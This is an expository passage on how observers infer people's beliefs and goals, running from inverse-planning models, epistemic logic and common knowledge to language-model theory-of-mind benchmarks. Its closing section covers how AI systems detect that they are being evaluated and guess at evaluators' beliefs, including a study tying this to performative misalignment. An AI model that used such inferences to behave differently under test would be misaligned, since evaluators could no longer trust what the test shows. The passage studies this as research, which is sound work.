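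Sixteen people rated the student's desires and his initial belief in 73 scenarios. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Baker and colleagues then tried simpler versions of the model. When they assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlation for beliefs fell to about zero, as expected, but the correlation for desires also fell, to 0.72. When they assumed that he didn't mind how far he walked, the correlations were 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs. A rule that used only the direction of his movements did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but worse on desires, at 0.62.

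In a second experiment, participants could see the walker but not the food carts, and had to work out from his path which cart was where. The full model's predictions correlated with the participants' answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the rule based on movement. People apparently use what someone seems to believe as evidence about things they can't see themselves.

All these correlations measure how well the model predicts people's *judgements*. The student was a triangle on a screen, with no real desires that could make those judgements right or wrong. If people share a mistaken theory of how others act, a good model of their judgements will reproduce the mistake. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their original 78 scenarios because the student's behaviour in them didn't fit the assumption that he was rational. Real people sometimes walk past the lunch they want because they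 are distracted, and an observer has to interpret that behaviour too.

### Why behaviour doesn't separate goals from errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer without assuming that people are nearly rational. They describe a person by a goal and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including the person's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. They generously assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

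Even then, it is easy to prove that *any* goal fits the behaviour if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. Nora takes an umbrella exactly when she expects rain. She may want to stay dry and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want to get soaked and always choose the worst means of doing so. Ben could watch her every morning and never be able to tell which is true, because both accounts predict the same behaviour.

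Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The two accounts are almost equally simple by this measure, because a programmer can turn one into the other by putting a minus sign in front of the goal and another in front of the planner. The measure therefore gives Ben little reason to prefer the first account, even if the second seems absurdly contrived.

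Some of the simplest accounts of Nora's behavior are ones that nobody would accept. One is that she has no goals and just behaves as she does. Another is that her only goal at each moment is to do exactly what she is doing, so she never makes a mistake. An account that her friends would recognize is probably much longer, because it has to specify which biases she has and how strong they are. A full account would have to include details such as the fact that an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

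Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove this last point. They conjecture it partly because people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple theory of it. Their results also assume that the programming language is reasonable, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible account took a single character. But the problem of opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is serious by itself, because a helper who chose the wrong account would make sure that Nora got soaked.

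Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about AI systems that learn people's goals by watching them, but its result applies to any observer, including a friend, or a system that infers an evaluator's beliefs from the marks the evaluator gives. Yet friends often agree in their judgements of one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. This is a reason to be cautious about agreement, since two observers with the same assumptions will often agree even if those assumptions are false. Still, the assumptions are probably better than random, since the people who make them are human, like the people they judge.

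### Assumptions and questions that restore an answer

Baker and colleagues' model assumes that people usually choose effective means to their goals, which rules out the explanation that Nora wants to be soaked. An observer can also allow for particular mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work in which Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. This works if people have the biases that the model includes, but a bias it leaves out can look like an odd preference.

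Once Ben has made such an assumption, he can look for a situation where the remaining explanations predict different actions. He could tell Nora that it is certain to rain and see whether she takes the umbrella. If she believes him and still leaves it behind, she probably doesn't mind getting wet.

It can also help to look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which he could beat only with four tens. He has been betting confidently. She calls, so she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his behaviour that he has the tens. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from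 Bob's behaviour. This requires knowing what the program's variables stand for, and working out the equivalent for a human brain is much harder.

The easiest method is to ask. Suppose Ben asks Nora whether she expects rain, and she answers such questions correctly nine times in ten. If she says no, the probability that she expects rain falls to about 0.02 if he assumed a 0.8 chance that she minds getting wet, and to about 0.06 if he assumed 0.4. Her answer reduces the difference between the two estimates from about 0.21 to 0.04.

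Nora's answer is just more behaviour, and someone who wanted to mislead him might have said the same thing. It helps only if he assumes that she usually knows what she expects and says so. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that people's accounts of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. This is a serious problem for questions about what Nora wants from life, but a much smaller one for a question about the weather.

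### Agents who know what they know

Standard *epistemic logic*, which philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to reason about knowledge, makes a much stronger assumption about self-knowledge than Ben needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the logic with Zoe, who can hear her yard but can't see it. The yard has a hen, which always clucks, and no dog. A dog there would never bark, so Zoe can't tell a yard with only a hen from one that also has a dog. In this logic, she knows whatever is true in every situation she can't distinguish from the actual one, so she knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

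The logic also implies that Zoe knows both these facts about her own knowledge. In either of the situations she can't tell apart, she would know about the hen and be ignorant about the dog. Writing K for "she knows that" and ¬ for "not", the two general principles are:

- *positive introspection*: K*p* → KK*p* (the KK principle)
- *negative introspection*: ¬K*p* → K¬K*p* (if she doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't)

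The standard system, S5, includes both. They hold because S5 assumes that "can't tell apart" sorts all possible situations into separate groups, and that all the situations in a group look the same to her. Positive introspection requires this relation to be *transitive*, meaning that if she can't tell *x* from *y* and can't tell *y* from *z*, she can't tell *x* from *z*. Margins for error break this rule, as in Williamson's row of rods.

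Negative introspection fails for a more ordinary reason. Suppose Nora believes that the job offer is open until Friday, but it closes on Wednesday. She doesn't know that it is open until Friday, because it isn't. But she thinks she knows it, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. An agent in S5 can never mistake a false belief for knowledge. If Ben modelled Nora as such an agent, he would take her saying "I know it's open until Friday" as proof of the deadline, and he would assume that she could list everything she didn't know.

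Logicians can drop either principle or both. The system S4 keeps positive introspection without negative introspection, so Nora can be wrong about the date without knowing that she is ignorant of it. The system T drops both, and still requires that whatever she knows is true and that she knows everything that follows from what she knows. (This last requirement is also unrealistic, since nobody knows every consequence of the axioms of arithmetic.)

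Dropping positive introspection, the principle that agents know what they know, can also affect an agent's beliefs. Klein, Roy and Gratzl, in *Knowledge, belief, normality, and introspection*, studied two logics that are equivalent when this principle holds. Without it, the logic of belief stays the same in one but changes significantly in the other, where it no longer follows all the basic rules that such logics normally share. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada (2019), in *Introspection as an Action in Relational Models*, instead treat introspection as something an agent does. On their approach, Nora can know something without knowing that she knows it, then gain one more layer of knowledge by reflecting.

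### Knowledge that everyone knows everyone has

Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, defines levels of knowledge within a group. People have *mutual knowledge* of a fact if they all know it. They have second-level mutual knowledge if they all know that they all know it, third-level if they all know *that*, and so on. They have *common knowledge* if they have mutual knowledge at every level.

Lederman illustrates the difference with a game from an article by Daniel Greco. Each student in a class writes down the name of a US state, and everyone wins $10 if they all write the same one, as long as it isn't the state they are in. Just before the game, the professor mentions to the whole class that she grew up in Maine, so "Maine" is an obvious choice. If she instead whispers this to each student and says she is telling nobody else, every student knows the same fact but has little reason to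 expect the others to write "Maine".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example that requires reasoning about several levels of knowledge. Two people at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone messy has wiped her face. Everyone already knew that someone was messy, but each messy diner thought she might be clean, in which case the other would have seen no messy faces. When nobody moves after the first ring, each messy diner realizes that the other must have seen a messy face and that it can only be her own. At the second ring, both reach for a napkin. With *k* messy diners, it takes *k* rings.

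Lederman rejects the common objection that nobody can have common knowledge because nobody can have infinitely many beliefs. He replies that people have infinitely many beliefs all the time. For every whole number above zero, for instance, he believes that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly that many times. Margins for error are a bigger problem, because they leave Nora with too few layers of knowledge for her and Ben to have common knowledge that she feels cold. People also have trouble with a finite number of levels. Lederman cites experiments in which they were essentially at chance when they had to remember reports with six nested attitudes.

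One alternative is to base common knowledge on a shared situation. If two diners hear a loud quarrel at the next table, they don't need to work through the levels one at a time. Lederman describes a proposal that a fact is public if people are in a situation that guarantees both that the fact is true and that they all know they are in that situation. Perfect reasoners could derive every level from this. But the proposal requires a situation that nobody could be in without knowing it. That is luminosity for a whole group, so Williamson's argument threatens this proposal too.

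The forum post *contra common knowledge* argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world. This matters for results that depend on it, such as Robert Aumann's theorem that two people can't "agree to disagree". The theorem says that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for something are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal. The post notes that the theorem doesn't require situations to divide neatly into groups, as Dov Samet showed, but that it does require transitivity. The theorem therefore covers people who lack negative introspection, meaning that they don't always know when they don't know something. But when they do know something, they must know that they know it.

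### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that even very many levels of mutual knowledge can have quite different effects from common knowledge. In this version, with invented payoffs, there is a street market near the hospital on some days, and only Nora learns whether it is on. If it is on and both she and Ben go, each gains 2. Anyone who goes alone, or when there is no market, loses 4, and anyone who stays at work gets 0. When the market is on, Nora's computer automatically e-mails Ben's, his automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of going missing, and Nora and Ben can each see how many messages their own computer has sent.

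The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses a probability of 0.51 for the state in which no message is sent and 0.49 for the other, and this example uses the same numbers. If Ben receives nothing, either there is no market (0.51) or there is one and Nora's message was lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). He can be 99 per cent sure that there is no market, so he stays.

Suppose the market is on but Nora gets no confirmation. Either her message went missing, a chance of 0.01, or it arrived and the confirmation went missing, a chance of 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. It is slightly more likely that her message went missing, in which case Ben will stay. With these payoffs, she should go only if she is more than two-thirds sure that he will go, so she stays.

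Next, suppose that Ben receives Nora's first message and sends a confirmation, but hears nothing more. By the same calculation, his confirmation probably went missing. If it did, Nora is in the position just described and will not go, so Ben does not go either. The same reasoning applies after every later message. At least ten messages arrive on about 90 per cent of market days, yet two perfectly rational people never go to the market, although both may know that it is on and know that the other knows. If it were common knowledge that the market was on, each would have good reason to go as long as the other was going.

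Real people would probably go after one or two messages, and they would do well. Suppose Nora goes whenever the market is on, and Ben goes whenever he receives her first message. On market days she gains an average of 1.94 (0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4). The plan fails for perfect reasoners only because Nora would change her mind whenever the confirmation didn't arrive, and Ben would have to allow for that.

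If the computers sent no confirmations, she would have no such reason to change her mind. She would always be 99 per cent sure that Ben had received her message, and he would know when he got it that she was going. The plan would work even for perfect reasoners, even though they would have fewer levels of knowledge. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar result by adding a mediator who informs both players in the same way. As long as messages go missing rarely enough, the players can coordinate on the more rewarding choice with only mutual knowledge. But *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and can hold with more than two players.

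For these reasons, many theorists work with weaker substitutes for common knowledge. Dov Monderer and Samet proposed a version in 1989 in which everyone is at least, say, 99 per cent confident of something, at least 99 per cent confident that everyone else is, and so on at every level. Nora and Ben meet this condition when her single message arrives and there are no confirmations. Their confidence does not fall to 98 per cent and then 97 at higher levels, as it would in a chain of separate reports, because every level depends on whether the same message arrived. With endless confirmations they never meet the condition, because one of them always thinks their own last message is slightly more likely than not to have gone missing.

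## How well language models track what people know and believe

Suppose Nora uses a language model as an assistant at work. It might have to infer from a report of a mix-up on the ward what each nurse thought was happening. If Nora says her job offer is open until Friday when it really closes on Wednesday, the model would have to distinguish her belief from the actual deadline. Or it might have to estimate from her questions how much she knows about employment contracts, to decide how much to explain.

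A model that does well at one of these tasks may do badly at the others. The author of a story decides what the characters believe, and the text usually contains everything a reader needs to work it out. When a user states a belief, the model doesn't have to infer it but does have to acknowledge it, even if it is false. What a real person knows is usually not stated anywhere, so the model has to estimate it from whatever that person writes, and researchers need a criterion for scoring the estimate.

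### Characters in stories

The early tests used false-belief stories like the one about Vicki's violin. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's newest models solved most of these stories, while older models solved few or none. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". A woman who can't see inside reads the label, and the models correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate.

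Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories. In one version the bag is transparent, so the woman can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the bag was full of chocolate. Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average score, because a model that had only learned how such stories usually go would also do well on the standard versions. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so his result is no longer evidence about current models, but his reason for distrusting high scores still applies.

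A correct answer can also hide mistakes about what else the characters believe. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, yet wrongly infer that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob doesn't know the ball has moved, so he should think Alice believes it is still in the box.

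To expose such mistakes, Bawatneh and colleagues had models write out all the relevant beliefs in 895 short stories. For each story, a model had to list the facts, what each character believed about them, and what characters believed about one another's beliefs. The researchers compared this with a reference list, using a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's entries that match the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the model found. The reference lists average about 25 entries. If a model writes 20 entries and 14 match a 25-entry list, its precision is 0.70, its recall is 0.56 and its F1 is about 0.62. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had the highest F1 of the nine models tested, also about 0.62.

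The models were better at listing facts than at working out which characters believed them. In a second task, ten models had to classify each belief on a list in several ways. They had particular trouble judging whether a piece of information was private, shared between some characters or known to everyone, and no model classified more than 75 per cent of the beliefs correctly in this way.

Listing beliefs and answering questions were also rather different skills. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, came second of nine models at listing beliefs but last at answering ordinary questions about the same stories. Bawatneh and colleagues found cases in which a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about something that had happened while she was away.

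Gemini's score of 0.62 measures how well its lists matched those of another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't mean that Gemini missed 38 per cent of what the characters believed. Claude's own lists scored only 0.73 when the researchers compared them with lists that people had written for 21 other stories. The researchers used a third model, GPT-5, to decide which entries matched. When they replaced it with Llama 3.3 70B, the scores they recalculated rose by 14 to 19 points on a scale of 100, but the models' ranking hardly changed, which makes the ranking more reliable than the scores.

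Most of these stories are only a few sentences long. In a longer conversation, people change their minds, and a model may need to remember what someone used to think. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested this with dialogues in which a character's belief changes at a known point. In one, Alex assumes that a restaurant accepts same-day bookings, then learns from the manager that it requires 24 hours' notice. Six models answered four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

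On average, the models correctly identified a character's belief after the change 64 per cent of the time, but the character's belief before it only 28 per cent of the time. The two smallest models scored 12 and 16 per cent on earlier beliefs. Scores so far below chance suggest that these models tended to choose a particular wrong answer, presumably the character's new belief. The young children in Gopnik's experiments made a similar mistake about their own earlier beliefs. Yet the models correctly identified when the change had happened 68 per cent of the time on average.

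All six were small or fairly old models, such as GPT-4o-mini from 2024. Llama 3.3 70B, also from 2024, was the best at recalling earlier beliefs, scoring 41 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues used language models to write the dialogues and check the questions, and they did not give the test to people. Some questions may therefore confuse people too, though this wouldn't easily explain why the models did so much better on new beliefs than on old ones.

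### Using a belief to decide what to do

A model may correctly answer where Vicki will look for her violin, yet fail to tell her that the violin has moved when it is helping her get ready for a concert. In story tests, the model is asked directly what someone believes, but in most situations nobody asks, and the model has to recognize for itself that someone's belief matters.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add that a model may be able to answer story questions from patterns in the text without representing anyone's beliefs. They therefore had models and people play games that reward anticipating an opponent.

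In the *inspection game*, the player was an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, and an employer chose at the same time whether to inspect. The employee wanted to be working when the employer inspected and shirking when it didn't. The employer was a computer program that tracked how often the employee worked and allowed for how its own choices would affect what the employee expected. An employee who always shirked would therefore do badly.

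| Player | Rounds spent working | Rounds in which the player switched | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 46% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 53% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 4% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 47% | 70% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0.4% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 40% | 39% | 0.50 |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, earned about as much as the 67 human players. GPT-4.1, from April of that year, shirked in nearly every round and earned much less. But when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before making its own, its predictions were better than chance and it earned as much as people did. It could anticipate the employer but apparently didn't use that ability until the prompt required it to, which is what critics of story tests worry about.

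A higher payoff doesn't necessarily mean that a model understood the employer better. DeepSeek's model also earned much more when it predicted first, even though its predictions were no better than chance. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash earned more too, although its predictions were worse than chance. Having to make a prediction may have helped these models mainly by getting them to vary their choices. Groups of players that switched more often tended to earn more.

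The researchers used rock-paper-scissors to test whether players could adjust to three programs of different sophistication. The simplest program did not try to anticipate the player. The next one did, and the most sophisticated also allowed for the player's attempts to anticipate it. To win consistently, a player should think one step further than the opponent. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. People did slightly worse as the programs became more sophisticated, whereas GPT-5 did better.

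However, GPT-5 could see a record of the last ten rounds, which people had to remember, and it had no time limit, while people had three seconds to choose. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would have made the comparison fairer. The opponents were programs that followed fixed rules, so a player might beat them by finding a pattern in their moves, without attributing beliefs to them.

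Sohail and colleagues compared the players' choices with several mathematical models of decision-making. In the inspection game, the model that best fitted both GPT-5's choices and people's was one in which the player takes account of what the opponent expects. But when the researchers used this model to simulate GPT-5, the simulated player switched in only 43 per cent of rounds, whereas GPT-5 had switched in 53 per cent. The model's better fit is some evidence that GPT-5 reasoned about the employer's expectations, but a different process might have produced similar choices.

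### Beliefs that users state

When a user states a belief, a model does not have to infer it. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested whether models could acknowledge such beliefs. They gave 24 models the 13,000 questions in their 2025 benchmark, KaBLE. In some of the questions, a user states a belief and then asks the model whether she holds it. For example, if Nora writes that she believes adults have 300 bones and asks whether she believes this, the right answer is yes, even though adults normally have 206.

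GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 per cent of the time when the user's belief was true, but only 64.4 per cent when it was false. For DeepSeek R1, a model designed to reason at length before it answers, accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

The newer models in the study answered correctly about 95 per cent of the time when asked about a third person's false beliefs, compared with about 63 per cent for a user's own false beliefs. If the models couldn't represent a belief they had reason to reject, they should have failed at both.

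A habit of correcting mistakes explains this difference better. Companies train their models to give accurate information, and people don't usually ask an assistant whether they believe something they have just said they believe. A model may treat such a question as a request to check the claim. It would then, in effect, be using Evans's method on someone else's beliefs, considering only whether they are true. This would give the right answer whenever the user's belief was true, which fits the high scores on true beliefs.

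The habit could still do harm. To correct Nora, an assistant could tell her that she does believe adults have 300 bones, but that the real number is 206. If it only answers "no", it tells her something false about herself and doesn't explain her mistake. And an assistant that loses track of what she believes about the deadline for her job offer may not detect that she is about to miss it.

KaBLE's yes-or-no questions can't fully separate a habit of correction from a narrower failure to keep track of the user's beliefs. Asking the model to predict what the user will do would help. Suppose Nora tells a model that she always replies to offers on the last possible day and believes this one is open until Friday. The model has also been given a letter that sets the deadline as Wednesday. If it predicts that she will reply on Friday, it has kept track of her false belief and used it, regardless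 of how it would have answered "Do I believe that the offer is open until Friday?"

KaBLE tested models from 2024 and early 2025, along with some older ones. OmniToM covers somewhat newer models but has no questions about a user's own beliefs. In its classification task, GPT-5 was right 83 per cent of the time about whether a character's belief was true, false or of unknown truth. This is little evidence that GPT-5 would acknowledge a user's mistaken belief, since the models in KaBLE were much better with other people's beliefs than with the user's.

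### What real people know

*Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026) tested whether a language model could help colleagues find out who knows what by reading old messages. The study used 27,188 messages that 43 people had written over seven and a half years on Slack, their company's chat service. Models picked out technical terms from each person's messages and judged whether the person knew them. Then 27 of the 43 rated their own knowledge of the terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' estimates.

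All seven models were available by October 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the self-ratings, with an average error of 21 points, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 23, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 27, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 28, and three OpenAI models at about 33. One of the OpenAI models, GPT-5, had beaten people at rock-paper-scissors, so being good at anticipating an opponent evidently doesn't guarantee being good at estimating what someone knows.

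An average error of 21 points is hard to judge without a comparison, and Watanabe and Ishimaru don't report how well a constant guess would have done. People gave their ratings in steps of 5. If they had used all 21 possible ratings equally often, always guessing 50 would have given an average error of about 26 points. Only the two Gemini models, out of seven models, would have done better than that.

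The ratings were probably not spread so evenly, because people tend to know the terms they use in their own messages. If the ratings had been spread evenly between 50 and 100, guessing 75 every time would have been off by only about 14 points, well below any model's error. The average errors therefore can't show whether even the best model learned anything useful about individuals.

The answer format may also have lowered the models' scores. The models chose between "known", "maybe known" and "unknown", where "unknown" meant there was not enough evidence that the person knew the term. If the researchers treated "unknown" as a rating of 0, a model that found no evidence would have received the same score as one that predicted the person didn't know the term at all.

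Having more messages from a person didn't reliably make Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate. The number per person ranged from 3 to 10,819. The model tended to make large errors about people who had written very little, but it was no more accurate about the most active users than about moderately active ones. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that much of what people write at work, such as a quick thank-you or a message to arrange a meeting, reveals little about their expertise.

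People are also poor judges of their own knowledge, so some of the apparent errors may have been the participants' rather than the models'. *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2026) avoided this problem by testing participants on 30 factual statements about a type of product, such as bicycles or digital cameras. Participants then read a story about someone's needs and chatted with an automated shopping assistant to find the product that fitted best. The researchers collected 515 of these conversations. They classed people in roughly the bottom fifth of test scores as novices, those in the top fifth as experts, and everyone else as intermediate.

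The researchers then used GPT-4.1-mini, from 2025, and Llama 3.3 70B to identify each person's level from conversations. The models were right between 21 and 49 per cent of the time, depending on the instructions and on whether they were given examples first. ModernBERT, the best of the models the researchers trained for the task, reached 52 per cent. But about 60 per cent of people were intermediate by definition, so always answering "intermediate" should be more accurate than any of these models.

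A program that always answered "intermediate" would never identify a novice or an expert, so Kostric and colleagues also calculated an F1 score for each level and averaged the three. This gives novices and experts as much weight as the larger intermediate group. The best result was 0.38, from Llama. With these group sizes, always answering "intermediate" would score 0.25, and choosing a level at random would score about 0.31. Llama may have inferred a little about people's knowledge from their conversations.

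A human reader might not have done much better, because novices and experts wrote in similar ways. Experts mentioned more technical features per conversation (9.0 compared with 6.8), but they also wrote more altogether, so someone who writes a lot could easily look like an expert. Technical features made up 63 per cent of the phrases experts used to describe either features or intended uses, compared with 60 per cent for novices.

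Participants' ratings of their own expertise were only weakly related to their test scores. This is a reason to be cautious about the workplace study, which used self-ratings as its only criterion. Kostric and colleagues argue that the test is the better measure, because experts by test score found the right product more often than novices did (40 per cent of the time compared with 36). Self-described experts did worse than self-described novices (36 per cent compared with 44). But each of the tested groups had about 100 people, so the difference between experts and novices by test score amounts to only about five people and could easily be chance.

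### Asking a question first

An assistant often has to judge what a user knows from much less than a whole conversation. Cao and Huang (2026) point out in *Clarify User Expertise* that a doctoral student in computer science may be a novice in quantum mechanics and still use its vocabulary in a question. A user can also copy a technical question from a website without understanding it.

Cao and Huang had GPT-4o, from 2024, and the much newer DeepSeek V4-Pro judge a user's expertise from a single question, on a five-level scale from novice to expert. The models were right 16 to 22 per cent of the time, and random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that the models were bad at the task, because the researchers assigned users' levels separately from the questions. A novice and an expert could ask exactly the same question, in which case no reader could reliably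 have told them apart.

The models could also answer "unknown", which was arguably the best answer. GPT-4o gave that answer 83 per cent of the time for one set of questions but 28 per cent for another. It often changed its answer when the researchers repeated a question, as one would expect if it was guessing.

The obvious remedy is to ask the user something before answering. In Cao and Huang's method, PASSING, the model chooses what to ask and how to phrase it. It learned its strategies by practising on simulated users, some of whom refused to answer questions that were badly phrased or too demanding. It asks questions that reveal what users know and how they reason, not just how they rate themselves, so their answers serve partly as a test.

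After an average of just 1.2 questions, models using this method correctly identified the level of simulated users 77 to 87 per cent of the time. With human participants, they were right 56 to 77 per cent of the time. All of these figures are far above chance. Asking also worked best for the couples that Eyal and colleagues studied.

However, the human participants only played the part of novices or experts in the subjects they asked about, each using a list of concepts that someone at their assigned level should know. This probably made the levels easier to tell apart than they would be in real life, where a novice may confidently use an advanced term they only half understand, and an expert in a hurry may give a short answer that sounds like a beginner's. The simulated users were even more artificial, because they were language models from which Cao and Huang had withheld some of the relevant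 knowledge, withholding more from novices than from experts.

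## What an AI system can infer about its evaluators

An assistant that isn't sure how much a user knows can ask, but during a test it usually can't ask the evaluator anything useful, because explaining the test would spoil it. It has to infer what it can about the evaluator from the material it is given and from what it learned in training.

Suppose Nora's hospital is considering an AI system to draft discharge letters, and she spends an afternoon testing it. The system might infer from her requests that this is a test. It might also infer what she can observe, for instance that she sees the finished letters but not the patients' records, and what she believes about a letter or wants from it. The system could be right about one of these and wrong about the others, for example by recognizing the test but misjudging what Nora is testing for.

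Researchers have measured *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, in many models. They have far less evidence about how well models judge what an evaluator can observe, and most of it is single transcripts. Experiments show that some models act on guesses about what evaluators believe and want, but not how often those guesses are right.

### Telling a test from ordinary use

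*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) contains 746 transcripts of language models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Some are chats, and others are longer sessions in which a model used software tools. Twelve models judged the transcripts by answering up to five questions about each, such as whether someone was likely to use the output or only to score it. A transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test.

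Li and colleagues summarize each model's performance as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary transcript, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

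An AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the transcripts. If the word "evaluation" in a question made a model more suspicious and raised every score by 0.1, the AUROC would stay the same. Li and colleagues chose the measure largely for this reason. The question can still distort the AUROC if it raises suspicion unevenly, for example, more for ambiguous real conversations than for obvious tests.

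The choice of questions also affected the results. A fixed set chosen for one model in an earlier study underestimated others by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to look for the best questions for each model. Even then, a model's answers could conflict. On two benchmarks built from realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never pointed to a test when asked about the motive for the request, but usually did when asked where the request came from. Both answers are defensible, since someone may well test a model with a real programming problem. It is hard to say whether GPT-5.4 "knew" that these were tests.

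Models' judgements of whether a transcript is a test also depend on which model wrote the replies. Li and colleagues gave six models about 50 real-use transcripts from each of the six and had them score how much each transcript looked like a test. The writer accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference because none of the transcripts was a test. Transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT's and 0.60 for Gemini's, and every judge found Claude's the most like ordinary use. The judges showed little favouritism towards their own families. The differences seem to come mainly from the models' writing style rather than the tasks users gave them.

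This can distort a measurement. If most of the tests came from Gemini and most of the real conversations from Claude, a judge could score well just by recognizing how Gemini writes. Replacing the last few replies with another model's didn't remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the judge's own model family where possible, and offer a partial statistical correction where it isn't. The scores from 0.76 to 0.89 are uncorrected, so small differences between models may not mean much.

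A user's writing style can also affect whether a model concludes that it is being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that text in the style of AI researchers raised the rate of "test" verdicts by 13 to 27 per cent across model families and sizes. Telling the models that they were in real use did not reliably change their verdicts. The inference is sensible because researchers write a lot of tests, but they also ask models for help with ordinary work, and a model that judges by style will mistake some of that work for a test.

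### How often a suspicion would be right

A good AUROC doesn't imply that a model is usually right when it suspects a test. That also depends on how common tests are, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model says "test" for 80 per cent of tests and for 20 per cent of ordinary conversations. (With only these two verdicts, its AUROC is 0.80, well within the range that Li and colleagues found.) Now suppose that tests make up 1 per cent of its traffic:

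| Out of 10,000 conversations | Model says "test" | Model says "ordinary" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Ordinary conversations | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |

The model classifies 2,060 conversations as tests and is right about 80 of them, or about 4 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a "test" classification raises the probability of a test from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, so it is evidence, but the conversation is still almost certainly ordinary. The model would have to cut its false alarms from 20 per cent to about 0.8 per cent for half of its "test" classifications to be right. In a collection like that of Li and colleagues, where 55 per cent of the transcripts are tests, 83 per cent of its "test" classifications would be right with the original error rates.

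It also matters what makes a model suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes work at the UK's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If Nora asks for a letter about an extremely rare drug reaction, the system may suspect a test because hardly anyone makes such a request. It would presumably be just as suspicious if a nurse with a real patient asked, so the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour on the ward. If it is suspicious because the patient database looks fake, the test is less informative, since the real database won't look fake.

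### What models notice without being asked

A model that can classify a transcript when a researcher asks may not do so while it is working, just as someone who can tell from a recording that the speaker comes from Wales may not think about it until asked. GPT-4.1 had a similar limitation in the inspection game.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on evaluation awareness, because a model that can't tell tests from real use when asked directly is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test. They also did not measure whether models act on what they recognize.

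Researchers can look for unprompted awareness of a test by reading a model's written reasoning, but companies often withhold this or release only a summary. *Propensity Inference* (2026) could analyse reasoning only for the models where it was consistently available. The rates at which models voice awareness also vary widely. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced it more often over its training, rising from 20 to 80 per cent of cases. They also cite work in which models that don't reason in writing voiced it less than 1 per cent of the time.

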